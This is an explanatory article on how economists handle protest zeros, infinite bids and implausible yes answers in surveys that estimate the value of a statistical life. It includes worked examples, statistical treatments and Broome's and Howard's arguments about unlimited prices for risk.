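# Protest answers and refusals to trade lives for benefits in surveys about risk

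## How surveys price a risk of death, and what a refusal looks like

Economists use surveys to find out how much people value small changes in their own risk of dying. Interviewers describe the change, name a sum of money, and ask whether the person would make the exchange. Governments can then compare the results with the cost of safer roads or cleaner air. Many people give usable answers. Others answer zero although they want the extra safety, say that no sum would be enough, or leave the question blank. A refusal is any response in which a person declines to state a finite trade between a risk and a benefit, and researchers disagree about what refusals mean.

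In November 1996, Swedish interviewers telephoned 2,029 adults and asked whether they would pay to reduce their risk of dying. *Robustness of VSL Values from Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Alberini 2005) reprints the wording. Interviewers told a man in his forties that 30 in 10,000 men his age would die during the next year. They then asked whether he would buy, at a given price, a hypothetical painless preventive treatment that would lower his own risk to 28 in 10,000 for that year only. The price varied from person to person, between 300 and 10,000 kronor.

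Four imaginary respondents to the telephone survey show how an answer can fail to reveal what a 2 in 10,000 change in risk is worth to the person giving it. Anna wants the treatment but refuses to pay 300 kronor, or anything at all, because she thinks the health service should provide it. Björn says yes to 300 kronor and would say yes to any other price, because he always chooses the safest option. Carin says she doesn't know. Dag is asked a question that the real survey did not include, which is how much he would have to be paid to let his risk rise by 2 in 10,000. He says no payment would be enough.

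### From an answer to a value

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get an improvement, such as a lower risk of death. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss, such as a higher risk of death. Dividing willingness to pay by the size of the cut in risk gives the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in the risk of death

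The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the standard illustration. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay 100 dollars, on average, to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That would mean one fewer death among them on average. Together they would pay 10 million dollars, so the value of a statistical life is 10 million dollars. Dividing 100 dollars by 1 in 100,000 gives the same answer. The same method applies to the Swedish survey, where the average person would have paid about 6,300 kronor for a cut of 2 in 10,000. That comes to roughly 31.4 million kronor, or 4.75 million dollars at the time.

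The figure is a rate of exchange between money and small risks spread over many people. Nobody in the example has offered 10 million dollars, and EPA stresses that the figure is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency has proposed renaming it the "value of mortality risk" and expressing it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units the 10 million becomes 10 dollars, which sounds much less like the price of a human life.

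Behind the division stands a model of choice. In the version Alberini sets out, a person has income w and a probability p of dying. Income brings satisfaction U(w) if the person lives and none if the person dies, so the expected satisfaction is (1 − p)U(w). Now raise p a little and ask how much extra income would leave the person exactly as well off as before. The answer, per unit of risk, is

U(w) ÷ [(1 − p) × U′(w)]

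where U′(w) is the satisfaction that one more dollar adds. The rate is high for someone whose life is good and to whom another dollar matters little. It is also finite, as long as another dollar adds something and death is not already certain. So in this model everyone has a price for a small enough risk, and a refusal has no place in it. Either the person has answered badly or the model is wrong about that person.

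The model also implies that the compensation people demand for a small rise in risk should be nearly the same as what they would pay for an equal cut. Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005), in *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life*, put the difference that standard theory allows at a few percentage points. However, the two questions differ in that people can pay only what they can raise but can demand any amount of compensation.

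### How the question shapes the refusal

All these surveys are stated-preference surveys, in which researchers infer how people value something from their answers to hypothetical offers. Economists call the method contingent valuation when researchers ask people directly for a sum, or ask them to say yes or no to one.

In the simplest format, respondents name an amount. In a second Swedish survey that Alberini reanalyzed, conducted by mail in 1998, people wrote down what they would pay to cut their own risk of dying in traffic by 10, 30 or 50 percent. A respondent can refuse by leaving the line empty or writing 0. The 0 is a protest zero if the person values the safety but rejects the question, the payment or the payer. People who have no money to spare or don't want the extra safety also write 0, so researchers often add a debriefing question about the reasons for the answer. When the question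 is about compensation, a refusal becomes an infinite bid, an answer that no sum would be enough. Rankin and Robinson (2018) reviewed 38 surveys in health, the environment and other fields in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, and note that protest can also take the form of an outrageously high demand.

Other researchers print a list of sums and have people mark the highest they would pay, or the lowest they would take. Anna marks 0. Dag, given a list of compensation payments, marks nothing, because even the largest is too small. Unless there is a box for "no amount", the researcher cannot tell him from someone who would have accepted twice the largest sum.

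Many surveys, including the Swedish telephone survey, ask people only to say yes or no to one sum. People find this easier than coming up with a figure, and in theory it gives them no reason to misstate what they would pay. But it hides refusals almost completely, because Anna's no looks the same as that of someone who found the price slightly too high, and Björn's yes the same as a keen buyer's.

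Follow-up questions recover some of the information that a simple refusal leaves out. *Age, Health, and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Krupnick, Alberini and colleagues, 2000) reports a survey of 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario. It offered them a product that they would take and pay for every year over ten years, and asked anyone who turned down two prices whether they would pay anything at all. For a product that cut the ten-year risk of death by 5 in 1,000, 19.4 percent would pay nothing. For a cut of 1 in 1,000, the share was 36.8 percent. It is hard to believe that more than a third of middle-aged and older people put no value on a lower chance of dying, but these zeros may not all be protests, since 31 percent of the whole sample doubted that the product would work. Most people who would pay nothing had also not considered whether they could afford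 it, which the researchers took to mean that they never intended to buy. Respondents could also answer "not sure", and the researchers counted those answers as noes because, like the noes, they grew more common as the price rose.

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in price, risk and other features. People who refuse to trade safety for other benefits pick the safest option every time, whatever it costs. But someone with a high but finite price would do the same if the researchers never made the risky option cheap enough. Guria and colleagues addressed this problem in a New Zealand road-safety survey that worked much like a choice experiment with only two features. Respondents imagined that their household had to move, either to an area with their current road risks and living costs, or to a cheaper one where the risk of death or injury on the roads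 was 20 percent higher. Each time someone chose the safer area, the computer made the other one cheaper. If they still chose the safer area when the other would save them 5,000 New Zealand dollars a year, the interviewer asked what sum would change their mind, and recorded it when they said that no finite sum would.

In an acceptable-risk question, respondents learn what benefits a new technology would bring and state the highest probability of a given harm they would tolerate in return. Those who refuse the trade answer 0 percent. This zero is ambiguous too, because a person who would accept a one-in-a-million chance may well type 0 into a box that takes only whole percentages.

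### Zero on one question, infinity on the other

Take a person who firmly believes that a life has no price. Psychologists call this a protected value if the holder says that no benefit, however large, could justify the trade. An interviewer who wants to know what she would pay for a safer car is asking her to name a price, and she may decline by answering zero. Ask her a year later what she would take to drive a more dangerous one, and she says that no amount would do. Her conviction has not changed in the meantime. (It could also have led her to accept every price for the safer car, but zero is the quicker way out of the conversation.)

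If she is one of ten respondents, the other nine might each pay 100 dollars to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000 and, for simplicity, accept 100 dollars to let it rise by as much. On the payment question, her zero lowers the average to 90 dollars, and the value of a statistical life falls from 10 million dollars to 9 million. On the compensation question, her answer is infinite, so there is no average. If an analyst replaces it with 20,000 dollars, the average is 2,090 dollars and the value of a statistical life is 209 million.

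In the New Zealand survey, half of the sample, 510 people, answered questions about a 20 percent rise and a 20 percent cut in risk. More than 90 of them named no finite sum as compensation for the rise. The median household would have paid 275 dollars a year for the cut and wanted 2,250 for the rise. Guria and colleagues lowered every answer above 20,000 dollars to that figure and counted refusals as 20,000, but the averages were still 1,672 for the cut and 6,280 for the rise.

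Refusals explain only part of the gap. If ninety of them are removed from the 500 compensation answers in the published table, the median drops to between 1,001 and 1,500 dollars, still more than three times the payment figure. Guria and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects real preferences, because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. They also allow for protest. Some people may resent a government that exposes them to danger and say that no amount of money would be acceptable, while others may feel they already pay enough tax and offer nothing. They add that some of the finite answers may also reflect a milder protest.

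Reporting the median is one way to limit the effect of refusals on the estimate. *Value of Statistical Life Analysis and Environmental Policy*, a 2004 white paper by EPA economists Dockins, Maguire and colleagues, cites Alberini's finding that different interpretations of the zeros change average willingness to pay significantly but hardly change the median. Alberini prefers the median for such reasons. But a government that wants to know what a whole population would pay needs the average, which refusals affect more, because the total is the average times the number of people.

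### Why governments need a number

A highway agency that cannot rebuild every dangerous junction has to choose among them. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) compares costs and prevented deaths in dollars. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses a value of 14.2 million dollars per statistical life for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from 9.1 million for 2012. At that value, preventing four deaths is worth 56.8 million dollars, which justifies a 50-million-dollar program. Preventing three is worth 42.6 million, which does not justify the same program unless it has other benefits. An executive order requires a formal analysis of this kind for any federal regulation with an expected economic impact of 100 million dollars or more.

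A regulator can do without a money value for lives. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting one on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in clean air rules, saying its earlier estimates were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The costs of such rules are still in dollars, so the comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of the lives saved. By May the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, was telling Congress that it would find a better figure, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026).

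How much refusals affect an official value depends on whether it comes from wages or surveys. EPA took its long-standing default value from 26 studies, of which 21 estimated how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs and five were contingent valuation surveys. Refusals hardly show up in wages, because people who would not take a dangerous job at any wage work somewhere else. New Zealand has based its official road-safety value on a survey since 1991.

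Guria and colleagues imagine a safety regulation whose repeal would save 80 million dollars and cause ten deaths. If an analyst values each death at 4 million, based on willingness to pay, the loss is 40 million and repeal looks worthwhile. If the analyst uses 10 million, on the ground that people facing a higher risk are owed their willingness to accept, the loss is 100 million and the rule stays. If the analyst included the infinite bids as people gave them, no rule that saves a life could ever be repealed, whatever it cost to keep.

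How an analyst should treat Anna's and Dag's answers depends on what the answers mean. They may be faulty data, in which case Anna's real value is an ordinary sum hidden by her annoyance about the payer, and the analyst should estimate it or leave her out. Or Dag may have answered the question correctly, in which case his price for the extra risk really is unlimited, and removing him would falsify the result. Or both may hold a moral rule against exchanging lives for money, in which case neither the zero nor the infinity measures anything, and a better-designed question about money would not uncover a price.

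## The case for treating refusals as faulty answers

If the health service declined to provide Anna's treatment but a pharmacy sold it, she might well buy it. Most economists who run these surveys regard the amount she would pay as her real answer and the zero she gave in the survey as an error.

Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson set out the standard version of this view of protest zeros in their handbook *Using Surveys to Value Public Goods* (1989). Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *When to Take "No" for an Answer*, list the usual causes: dislike of the payment method, doubts about the program or the body running it, too little information, ethical objections, trouble understanding the task, and the hope that others will pay. People can want the good and still answer zero for any of these reasons, so the zero doesn't measure how much they want it.

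An analyst who takes such zeros at face value therefore underestimates how much people care about safety, and a government that relies on the total will spend less on it. Anna's zero would help justify the lower spending, even though she protested because she wanted the health service to do more.

Economists have applied the argument to moral objections too. Rankin and Robinson quote a 1986 rule from the economist A. M. Freeman that people who think it unethical to name a sum, or who believe they already have a right to the good, "must be dropped from the sample when mean bids are calculated". In Freeman's view, someone who claims such a right still has a true valuation, but a zero bid does not indicate it.

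There is some evidence that some protesters are willing to pay. Atkinson and colleagues added about half a page of text to two British surveys, one on tropical wildlife and one on water shortages, urging people to set aside their doubts about corrupt officials or water companies. Protest zeros fell by about a third in both. Some of those people were probably willing to pay all along, although others may have named an amount because the researchers pressed them.

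### Sorting the zeros

To remove protest zeros, an analyst first has to find them. Halstead, Luloff and Stevens (1992), in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation*, reprint a typical set of questions. In 1989 they wrote to 1,500 households in New England. Some were told to imagine that budget cuts had ended the protection of the bald eagle, and that the bird would vanish from the region unless a private fund took over. Would they give a stated sum, between 5 and 150 dollars, every year for five years? Anyone who said no then had to pick a reason:

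- The sum is too high, but I would give a smaller one (with a space to write it in).
- The eagle deserves protection, but taxes and license fees should pay for it.
- The eagle is worth nothing to me.
- Protecting the eagle matters to me, but I won't put a dollar figure on it.
- Some other reason (with a space to explain).

A person who writes in a smaller sum has given an ordinary finite value, and someone to whom the eagle is worth nothing has given a true zero. Halstead and colleagues counted people as protesters if they wanted the money to come from taxes and license fees or would not name a figure. Of the 305 usable answers across all the species in the survey, 207 were zeros, and 98 of those were protests by this rule. About six in ten protesters objected to the method of payment, and the rest to putting a price on wildlife. Only a tenth of the people who gave zero said the animals were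 worth nothing to them.

Among respondents who answered zero, the largest group, 42 percent, chose "other" as their reason. Halstead and colleagues also worry that a printed list suggests reasons that respondents would not have thought of themselves, and that some respondents tick whichever sounds best. It is easier to tell a university researcher that taxes should pay for eagles than to admit not caring about them.

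"I can't afford it" usually counts as a true zero, because someone with nothing to spare would give up nothing for the good, however much she wants it. This convention can affect how a large share of refusals are classified. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* (2014), 353 of 645 people would not contribute to a bird conservation fund. Of these, 37 percent said they could not afford to and 32 percent said they already gave to another cause. The study counted both groups as true zeros, and counted the 11 percent who would not give to any such fund as protesters.

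Choice experiments need the same step, because a person who objects to the exercise can keep choosing the option in which nothing changes and nobody pays. *Economic valuation of a holistic rewilding approach in multifunctional landscapes* (2025), a German survey about the Oder Delta, used separate follow-up questions for people who chose that option every time, to distinguish real zeros from protests.

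People like Carin, who don't know, pose a related problem. An expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 1993 recommended offering a "no answer" option beside yes and no. *A general model for treatment of protests and no-answer responses* (Wu, Chen and Liou, 2017) reports that few surveys offer one, and that when they do, analysts mostly drop the people who choose it from the analysis.

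### How common protests are, and who decides

Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, put the share of protesters at about 20 percent across many studies. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, made the broadest count, with 254 samples from 157 environmental studies. On average 18 percent of respondents protested, and in one case 59 percent did. Protesters make up a larger share of zero answers, 50 to 73 percent in studies that Rankin and Robinson cite.

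These shares depend on sorting rules that differ from study to study, and the differences Rankin and Robinson found are hard to defend. Most researchers treat inability to pay as a true zero, but Barrio and Loureiro (2010) counted people who liked a proposal and could not afford it as protesters. Halstead and colleagues counted the refusal to put a dollar figure on an eagle as a protest, but Taylor and Armour (2002) recorded a true zero for a respondent who could not put a price on something that involved an unborn child. In a study of adding folic acid to flour, Dixon and Shackley (2003) counted "I am against universal additives in principle" as a true zero and the complaint that people should know about folic acid already as a protest, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Other researchers treat every unexplained zero as a protest, and at least one also counted unusually high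 and low sums.

Two analysts could therefore take the same questionnaires and report different shares of protesters and different estimates of value. Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies did not adequately report how protests were identified or handled, so readers often cannot check for this.

### What each treatment assumes

Suppose that 1,000 people answer a survey question about what they would pay to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Of these, 600 would pay 500 dollars on average, 200 give true zeros and 200 are protesters. The payers offer 300,000 dollars in total. The implied value of a statistical life depends on how the analyst treats the protesters.

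| Treatment of the 200 protesters | Total offered | People counted | Average | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | $300,000 | 800 | $375 | $3.75 million |
| Keep them as zeros | $300,000 | 1,000 | $300 | $3.0 million |
| Give each the payers' average | $400,000 | 1,000 | $400 | $4.0 million |

A road scheme that costs 3.5 million dollars per death prevented passes a cost-benefit test if the analyst drops the protesters and fails if she keeps them as zeros. The rule for separating protesters from true zeros can matter as much as the decision to drop or keep the protesters. If a stricter analyst counts 100 of the protesters as true zeros and drops the rest, the value of preventing a death is 3.33 million dollars. If a more generous analyst counts 100 true zeros as protesters and drops all 300, it is 4.29 million.

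Researchers usually drop protesters, which is harmless if the protesters would have answered, on average, like the 800 people who remain, with the same mix of payers and true zeros. Statisticians call this missing completely at random, meaning that whether an answer is missing is unrelated to the person or to the answer they would have given.

McGuirk, Stephenson and Taylor, as reported by Halstead and colleagues, defend keeping refusals as zeros because respondents judge a whole policy, including who pays and how. On this view, a person may like eagles and still find a scheme to protect them worthless because she detests the way it raises money, and her zero is then correct. Halstead and colleagues accept this argument for surveys about one particular scheme but think it fails when the aim is to value the good itself. Surveys that estimate the value of a statistical life have that second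 aim, since agencies apply the figure to many kinds of programs, funded in many ways.

An analyst who assigns protesters the average amount offered by payers assumes that no protester is actually indifferent to the benefit. A more careful method assigns each protester the average for people of similar age, income and education, but this helps only if those traits predict what people would pay.

The remaining methods are statistical models. The simplest, the Tobit model, keeps all the zeros and assumes that each may be a lower value recorded as zero, so it treats a protester as someone who wants the good very little. A spike model puts a certain share of the population at exactly zero and fits a smooth curve to everyone else. This suits true zeros well, but the analyst still has to decide which zeros belong in the spike.

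A double-hurdle model has one equation for whether a person accepts the exercise and another for how much she would pay. A zero can therefore mean either that she rejects the exercise or that she accepts it but would pay nothing. The results also show which sorts of people protest. Rankin and Robinson cite a review of health studies that judged the double-hurdle model the most suitable method. The model assumes that protesters, had they taken part, would have followed the same payment equation as everyone else.

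The selection model, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, also has two equations, but it allows for a hidden link between them. Perhaps people who are more willing to answer than their age and education suggest also offer more than their age and education suggest. Among people who do answer, the expected sum is then

prediction from personal traits + r × s × λ

where r is the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two equations and s is the spread of the unexplained part of the sums. The last term, λ, is large for people who seemed unlikely to answer and close to zero for those who seemed almost certain to. The analyst estimates r × s from the people who answered and uses it to work out what the others would have said. This requires the two unexplained parts to follow a joint bell curve. It also works much better with some variable that affects whether people answer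 but not how much they would pay, and such variables are rare.

With multiple imputation, the analyst fills each gap with a plausible answer. In one version, they predict the missing sum from everything else known about the person, find someone with a nearly identical prediction who did name a sum, and copy that person's answer. The analyst repeats this several times and combines the results, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty in the filled-in answers. This method assumes that two people who look alike in the data would give similar answers even if one of them protests.

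### Testing the treatments on real answers

These methods are hard to check because nobody knows what a protester would have said. Pennington, Gomes and Donaldson (2017), in *Handling Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, got around this by hiding answers they did know. Their data came from EuroVaQ, an online survey of more than 13,000 people in nine European countries about the value of a year of life in full health, or an equivalent gain such as somewhat better health over several years.

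Respondents first said whether they would pay anything for the gain. Those who said yes sorted 15 cards, showing sums from about $15 to $460,000, into amounts they would pay, would not pay and were unsure about, and then named their maximum. Those who said no picked reasons from a list. The researchers defined protest narrowly, counting only people whose sole reason was that the government should pay for health care, and treated everyone else who declined as a true zero. Between 6 and 10 percent of respondents protested, depending on the question.

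Pennington and colleagues took the 7,938 people who had answered a question about a 25-point improvement in health, on a scale of 100, lasting four years. They hid some of the answers in three different ways, then had each method reconstruct them. These are the averages, in dollars, from one set of reconstructions:

| Hidden answers | Real average | Selection model | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
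| A random 20 percent | 10,910 | 7,628 | 10,576 |
| People who protested on another question | 3,970 | 1,858 | 4,879 |
| Chosen so that high sums were likelier to vanish | 17,968 | 3,247 | 12,773 |

Multiple imputation came closer to the true average than the selection model every time. Over 500 repetitions, the selection model's estimate was 40 percent too low even when the missing answers were a random sample, which is the easiest case. This happened because the model assumes that answers follow a bell curve. A few people in the survey named enormous sums that pull up the average, and the model hardly ever produced sums that large.

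Imputation did badly in one situation, when the researchers left out people's answers to the other payment questions and hid the sums of those who had protested elsewhere. It overshot the real average of about 4,000 dollars by about 5,800. A survey with only one payment question is always in that position. The good results in the table depend largely on having several answers from each person.

Multiple imputation estimated that the actual protesters would pay, on average, 34 to 47 percent of what other people would. The selection model's estimate was 4 to 10 percent, which is hard to believe given its performance in the test. Some respondents protested on one question but named a sum on another. On four of the five questions, their sums were 53 to 86 percent lower than those of people who never protested. On the other question, about avoiding a coma, their sums were only slightly lower.

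If the 200 protesters in the invented survey were like this, each would be willing to pay about 40 percent of 375 dollars, or 150 dollars. The overall average would be 330 dollars and the value of a statistical life 3.3 million dollars, which falls between the results of dropping the protesters and counting them as zeros.

In EuroVaQ, the treatment of protesters made little difference to the average. For the 25-point improvement, the average was 10,807 dollars without the protesters, 10,354 with imputed answers for them, and would have been about 10,100 if they had been counted as zeros. This is only partly reassuring, because the narrow rule classed few people as protesters. Pennington and colleagues concede that the true zeros, which made up between 13 and 40 percent of the sample, may include some people who found the scenario implausible or had stopped paying attention.

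### Yes to the highest price

Some respondents err in the opposite direction and, like Björn, say yes whatever the price. In the Swedish telephone survey, 51 percent of those offered the treatment at 300 kronor said yes. At 10,000 kronor, the highest price, 29 percent still did.

No one in the survey was asked about a higher price, so the analyst has to guess how much more those 29 percent would have paid. Alberini fitted several standard curves to the same answers. One gave an average willingness to pay of 2.9 million kronor, another gave an infinite average, and a third gave minus 2,096 kronor. Alberini then looked for people who said yes although their circumstances and the price made a yes unlikely. Without the 59 most surprising of them, out of 1,660, the average calculated by the original researchers' method fell from 6,732 kronor to 3,767.

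Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, tabulated 86 studies, and in about 60 percent of them at least a fifth of respondents accepted the highest price on at least one question. To find out how high a price had to go before people stopped saying yes, they asked 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware to vote on a one-time tax of between 25 and 10,000 dollars to protect the red knot, a migrating shorebird. At 10,000 dollars, 23 percent voted for it. Only 12 percent of the sample had heard of the bird before.

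If the highest price in the survey had been 200 dollars, the average would have been 102 dollars per household. With prices up to 10,000 dollars, it was 2,254 dollars, or more than 15 billion dollars across the two states. Parsons and Myers do not believe this higher figure, noting that the average household gives about 4 dollars to wildlife conservation. When they gave less weight to people who were unsure of their vote, the average fell to 1,030 dollars, which is still implausible. They conclude that many respondents did not treat the money as real. Some voted to show support, and others voted with a smaller tax in mind than the one stated.

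On this view, saying yes at any price is as faulty as a protest zero, but analysts treat the two differently. They usually ask people why they declined to pay and seldom ask why they agreed. Dropping the protest zeros raises the average willingness to pay, and so does keeping the implausible yeses.

Statistics alone cannot find the faulty answers. Alberini fitted the Hamilton survey answers with models in which an unknown share of respondents always says yes, always says no, or answers at random. The estimates were that nobody always said yes and that 26 percent always said no. In a separate model, the estimate was that more than half answered at random, which Alberini rejected as implausible because respondents had done well on checks of their understanding. Such models give wrong estimates whenever the curve assumed for the genuine answers is slightly off.

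### The objection that protesters are different

The main objection to dropping protesters is that they differ from other respondents. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014), in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys*, warn that dropping protesters skews the sample if protest depends on who the respondents are or how the survey works. The 1993 expert panel, which included the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, feared that dropping them could leave a sample of "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

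Studies disagree about who protests. In Rankin and Robinson's review, protesters tend to be older, poorer and less educated, and in several studies are more often men, but nearly all of these patterns have exceptions. Halstead and colleagues could not tell protesters from other respondents by age, income, education, hunting, membership of environmental groups and similar traits. In EuroVaQ, protesters were about a year older than the rest and had much the same income, but would pay far less when they did name a sum. This is a problem for any method that fills in missing answers from personal traits, because people with similar traits can differ greatly in what they would pay.

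An analyst also cannot tell in advance whether excluding protesters will make an estimate too high or too low. Halstead and colleagues note that protesters may value the good more or less than average. The few studies available on health suggest that they value it less, while studies of environmental goods conflict. Wu and colleagues added protesters and no-answers to their analysis of a survey about a Taiwanese wetland, using a Heckman-type correction, and concluded that the usual practice of leaving them out had understated the wetland's value by 26 to 67 percent.

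Sorting protests from other answers also requires judgement. Frey and Pirscher asked 1,335 people in Germany how much extra they would pay for animal products from better-treated animals, and asked all of them for their reasons, including those who offered money. By their definition, 32 percent of the sample protested, but only 8 percent protested by offering nothing. The usual procedure, which questions only people who decline to pay, would have missed three quarters of the protesters. The sample came mostly from a university mailing list, so the shares may not hold for the general public, but the survey shows that people who offer money can also be protesting.

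Defenders of the standard approach can reply that every way of handling protest answers requires judgement. Keeping the zeros assumes that protesters would pay nothing, the one value that their explanations contradict. Since only a minority of answers are uncertain, it makes sense to show how much their treatment affects the results. Rankin and Robinson recommend comparing protesters with everyone else and, if the two groups differ, reporting the results with and without the protesters. Multiple imputation adds an estimate between those two.

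This reply is convincing for people like Anna, who name a sum on one question and protest on the next. They evidently can put a price on health, so it is reasonable to estimate the missing one. The reply is less convincing for a person who declines every time because she will not put a price on the good. Imputation will produce a sum for her as well, because it copies the answers of people who named one, but this does not show that she had a price.

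### Letting the answers do the sorting

Latent-class analysis can sort respondents without relying on the reasons they give. The analyst assumes that the sample contains a few hidden groups, each with its own pattern of answers, and estimates those patterns and the probability that each person belongs to each group. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, applied the method to a survey of 1,000 French adults about the risk of a fatal disease from pesticides in food. Respondents could pay more each year for food that cut the risk by 1 or 2 in 10,000. The first price was between 10 and 6,000 euros, and the second was double or half that, depending on the first answer.

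From the standard economic model they derived four tests of a sound set of answers:

- Willingness to pay should roughly double when the cut in risk doubles.
- It should hardly change when the starting risk moves from 3 to 4 in 10,000.
- It should not fall as income rises.
- It should not exceed income.

As a single group, the respondents passed the tests, at least when the analysis left out most of their later answers. The latent-class analysis split the answers into three groups, and only one, with 42 percent, passed all four tests. Its average willingness to pay was about 261 euros a year, and its value of a statistical life was roughly 2 million euros, compared with about 4 to 5 million from the usual analysis. Another group, with 29 percent, would pay a median of about 1,100 euros a year, but almost the same amount for a small cut in risk as for one twice as large.

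The remaining 29 percent were sensitive to the size of the cut but, according to the estimates, would pay more than 200,000 euros a year for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, nearly six times the average household's annual income. No one in the survey saw a price anywhere near that high. An estimate like this arises when people keep saying yes to whatever they are offered. These respondents tended to finish the survey faster and to worry more about pesticides.

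Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo propose using the value from the group that passed for the whole population, noting that its demographic make-up is close to the full sample's. But even this group failed an additional test, since its members would pay no more to protect the whole household than to protect themselves alone. Its members also did not stand out for their understanding, since respondents who got a practice question right, and those who spent longest on the survey, were most clearly overrepresented in the group that ignored the size of the risk.

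The proposal treats the other 58 percent of answers as distorted versions of the same kind of preference. Some must be distorted, because no ordinary household can spend 200,000 euros a year on safer food. But the tests come from a model in which everyone has a finite price for a small risk, so a person who has no such price will fail them however carefully she answers.

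## The case that an unlimited price can be a correct answer

In the standard model, everyone has a finite price for accepting a small enough risk of death, but the model doesn't guarantee a price for a large one. A person who calculates carefully can therefore be right to say that no sum would be enough for a large risk. Dag refused every payment for a rise of 2 in 10,000, and whether this argument supports his answer depends on how large a risk has to be before no payment is enough.

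### The price of a certain death

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, began with a test that economists use to judge public projects. The test compares the total that people who gain from a project are willing to pay with the total that people who lose from it are willing to accept. If the first total is larger and the gainers actually pay the losers, nobody ends up worse off. But if the project will kill someone at once and he cannot leave money to anybody, no finite payment would make up for his loss, because money is useless to him once he is dead. His price is therefore infinite by the ordinary definition of value.

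A single unlimited price would rule out any project, however many people it helped, and Broome thought that absurd. The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a solution in 1969, which most later work adopted. Governments usually know only that a project will raise the risk of death for many people, not whom it will kill. Each of those people will accept a modest sum for a small increase in risk, and adding up the sums gives a finite cost.

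Broome argued that this method exploits people's ignorance. Suppose a government plans to close the only treatment center for a rare and fatal disease, and a computer has put the names of the people who will die in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone faces a small risk and accepts a small payment, so the plan goes ahead. If someone opened the box, the people named in it would refuse every offer and the plan would fail. The method also favors a project that kills a thousand unknown people over one that kills a single known person. If people ignore a risk of one in ten million, a country of fifty million could kill five of them at random and count the cost as zero.

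Mishan argued in defense that each person knows his own interest best, so the analyst must accept the sum he names even if he is badly informed. Broome answered that the people who will die do not know their own interest, because they do not know they will die. The government does know that somebody will die, and that this person would refuse any offer if he knew.

Economists have a better reply than Mishan's, which is that people have to choose before they know how things will turn out. Someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, but nobody concludes that buying it was a mistake. People also regularly accept small risks in exchange for other benefits. Guria and colleagues point out that most people know driving is more dangerous than public transport and drive anyway, for the comfort and the time saved. This reply works for a person's choices about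 her own risk, which is what most surveys ask about. It is weaker as a defense of killing the thousand unknown people, because the government can be sure that a thousand people will die, whoever they are.

Broome did not think that an infinite price should rule out a project. The compensation test can show that a project harms nobody when compensation is possible, but it shows nothing either way when compensation is impossible, and the project may still do far more good than harm. He compared money with roses. No quantity of roses would make up for a serious injury, so an analyst who measured costs in roses would find infinite costs everywhere and should conclude that roses are a poor measure. On this view, a correct infinite bid in a survey shows that money cannot measure that loss, but not that the loss outweighs everything else.

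### Where the price runs out

The lecture *How to value a person's life* explains that the higher the risk of death, the less likely a person is to live to spend the payment, so she needs proportionally more money to accept the risk. By itself, this makes her price infinite only when death is certain. If there is also a limit to how much good money can do her, her price can become infinite at a much lower risk.

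The engineer Ronald Howard worked out an example in a 1980 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). Someone offers a man x dollars to swallow a black pill that has probability p of killing him instantly and painlessly. The man is 25, expects to live another 46 years and consumes $20,000 worth of goods a year. He would be roughly indifferent between his present prospects and an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. He would spend the x dollars on an annuity, which pays a fixed income for life.

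For a risk of 1 in 10,000, this man wants $243, which implies a value of a statistical life of $2.43 million. The compensation rises in proportion to the risk until about 1 in 100, and then faster. At 10.3 percent it becomes infinite. The risk in Russian roulette is 1 in 6, or about 17 percent, so no amount of money would persuade him to play.

Howard also imagined a white pill that removes a risk of death. Even a man facing certain death can pay only what he has, which in Howard's example is 363,000 dollars, the present value of everything he expects to consume beyond bare survival. It is therefore consistent for a person to refuse every finite offer for his life and still have a limit on what he would spend to save it.

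A simpler version shows where the cutoff comes from. Set the utility of being dead, meaning the satisfaction it brings, at 0. Let u(w) be the utility of a person's present wealth, and let U be a ceiling that no amount of money can lift her above. She accepts x dollars for a risk p if

(1 − p) × u(w + x) ≥ u(w)

However large x is, u(w + x) stays below U, so the left side stays below (1 − p) × U. A large enough payment therefore exists only if (1 − p) × U is greater than u(w), or in other words if

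p < 1 − u(w) ÷ U

Suppose her present wealth already gives her 90 percent of the utility that unlimited money could. The cutoff is then 10 percent, because unlimited money would raise her utility only from 0.9 to 1, which cannot make up for any larger chance of losing everything.

Suppose she has a million dollars, counting her future earnings, and her utility is 1 − 100,000 ÷ w. As her wealth w grows, this rises toward 1 but never reaches it. Solving for the payment gives x = 900,000 × p ÷ (0.1 − p).

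| Extra risk of death | Payment she needs | Payment ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $90 | $9.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,091 | $9.1 million |
| 1 percent | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 5 percent | $900,000 | $18 million |
| 9 percent | $8.1 million | $90 million |
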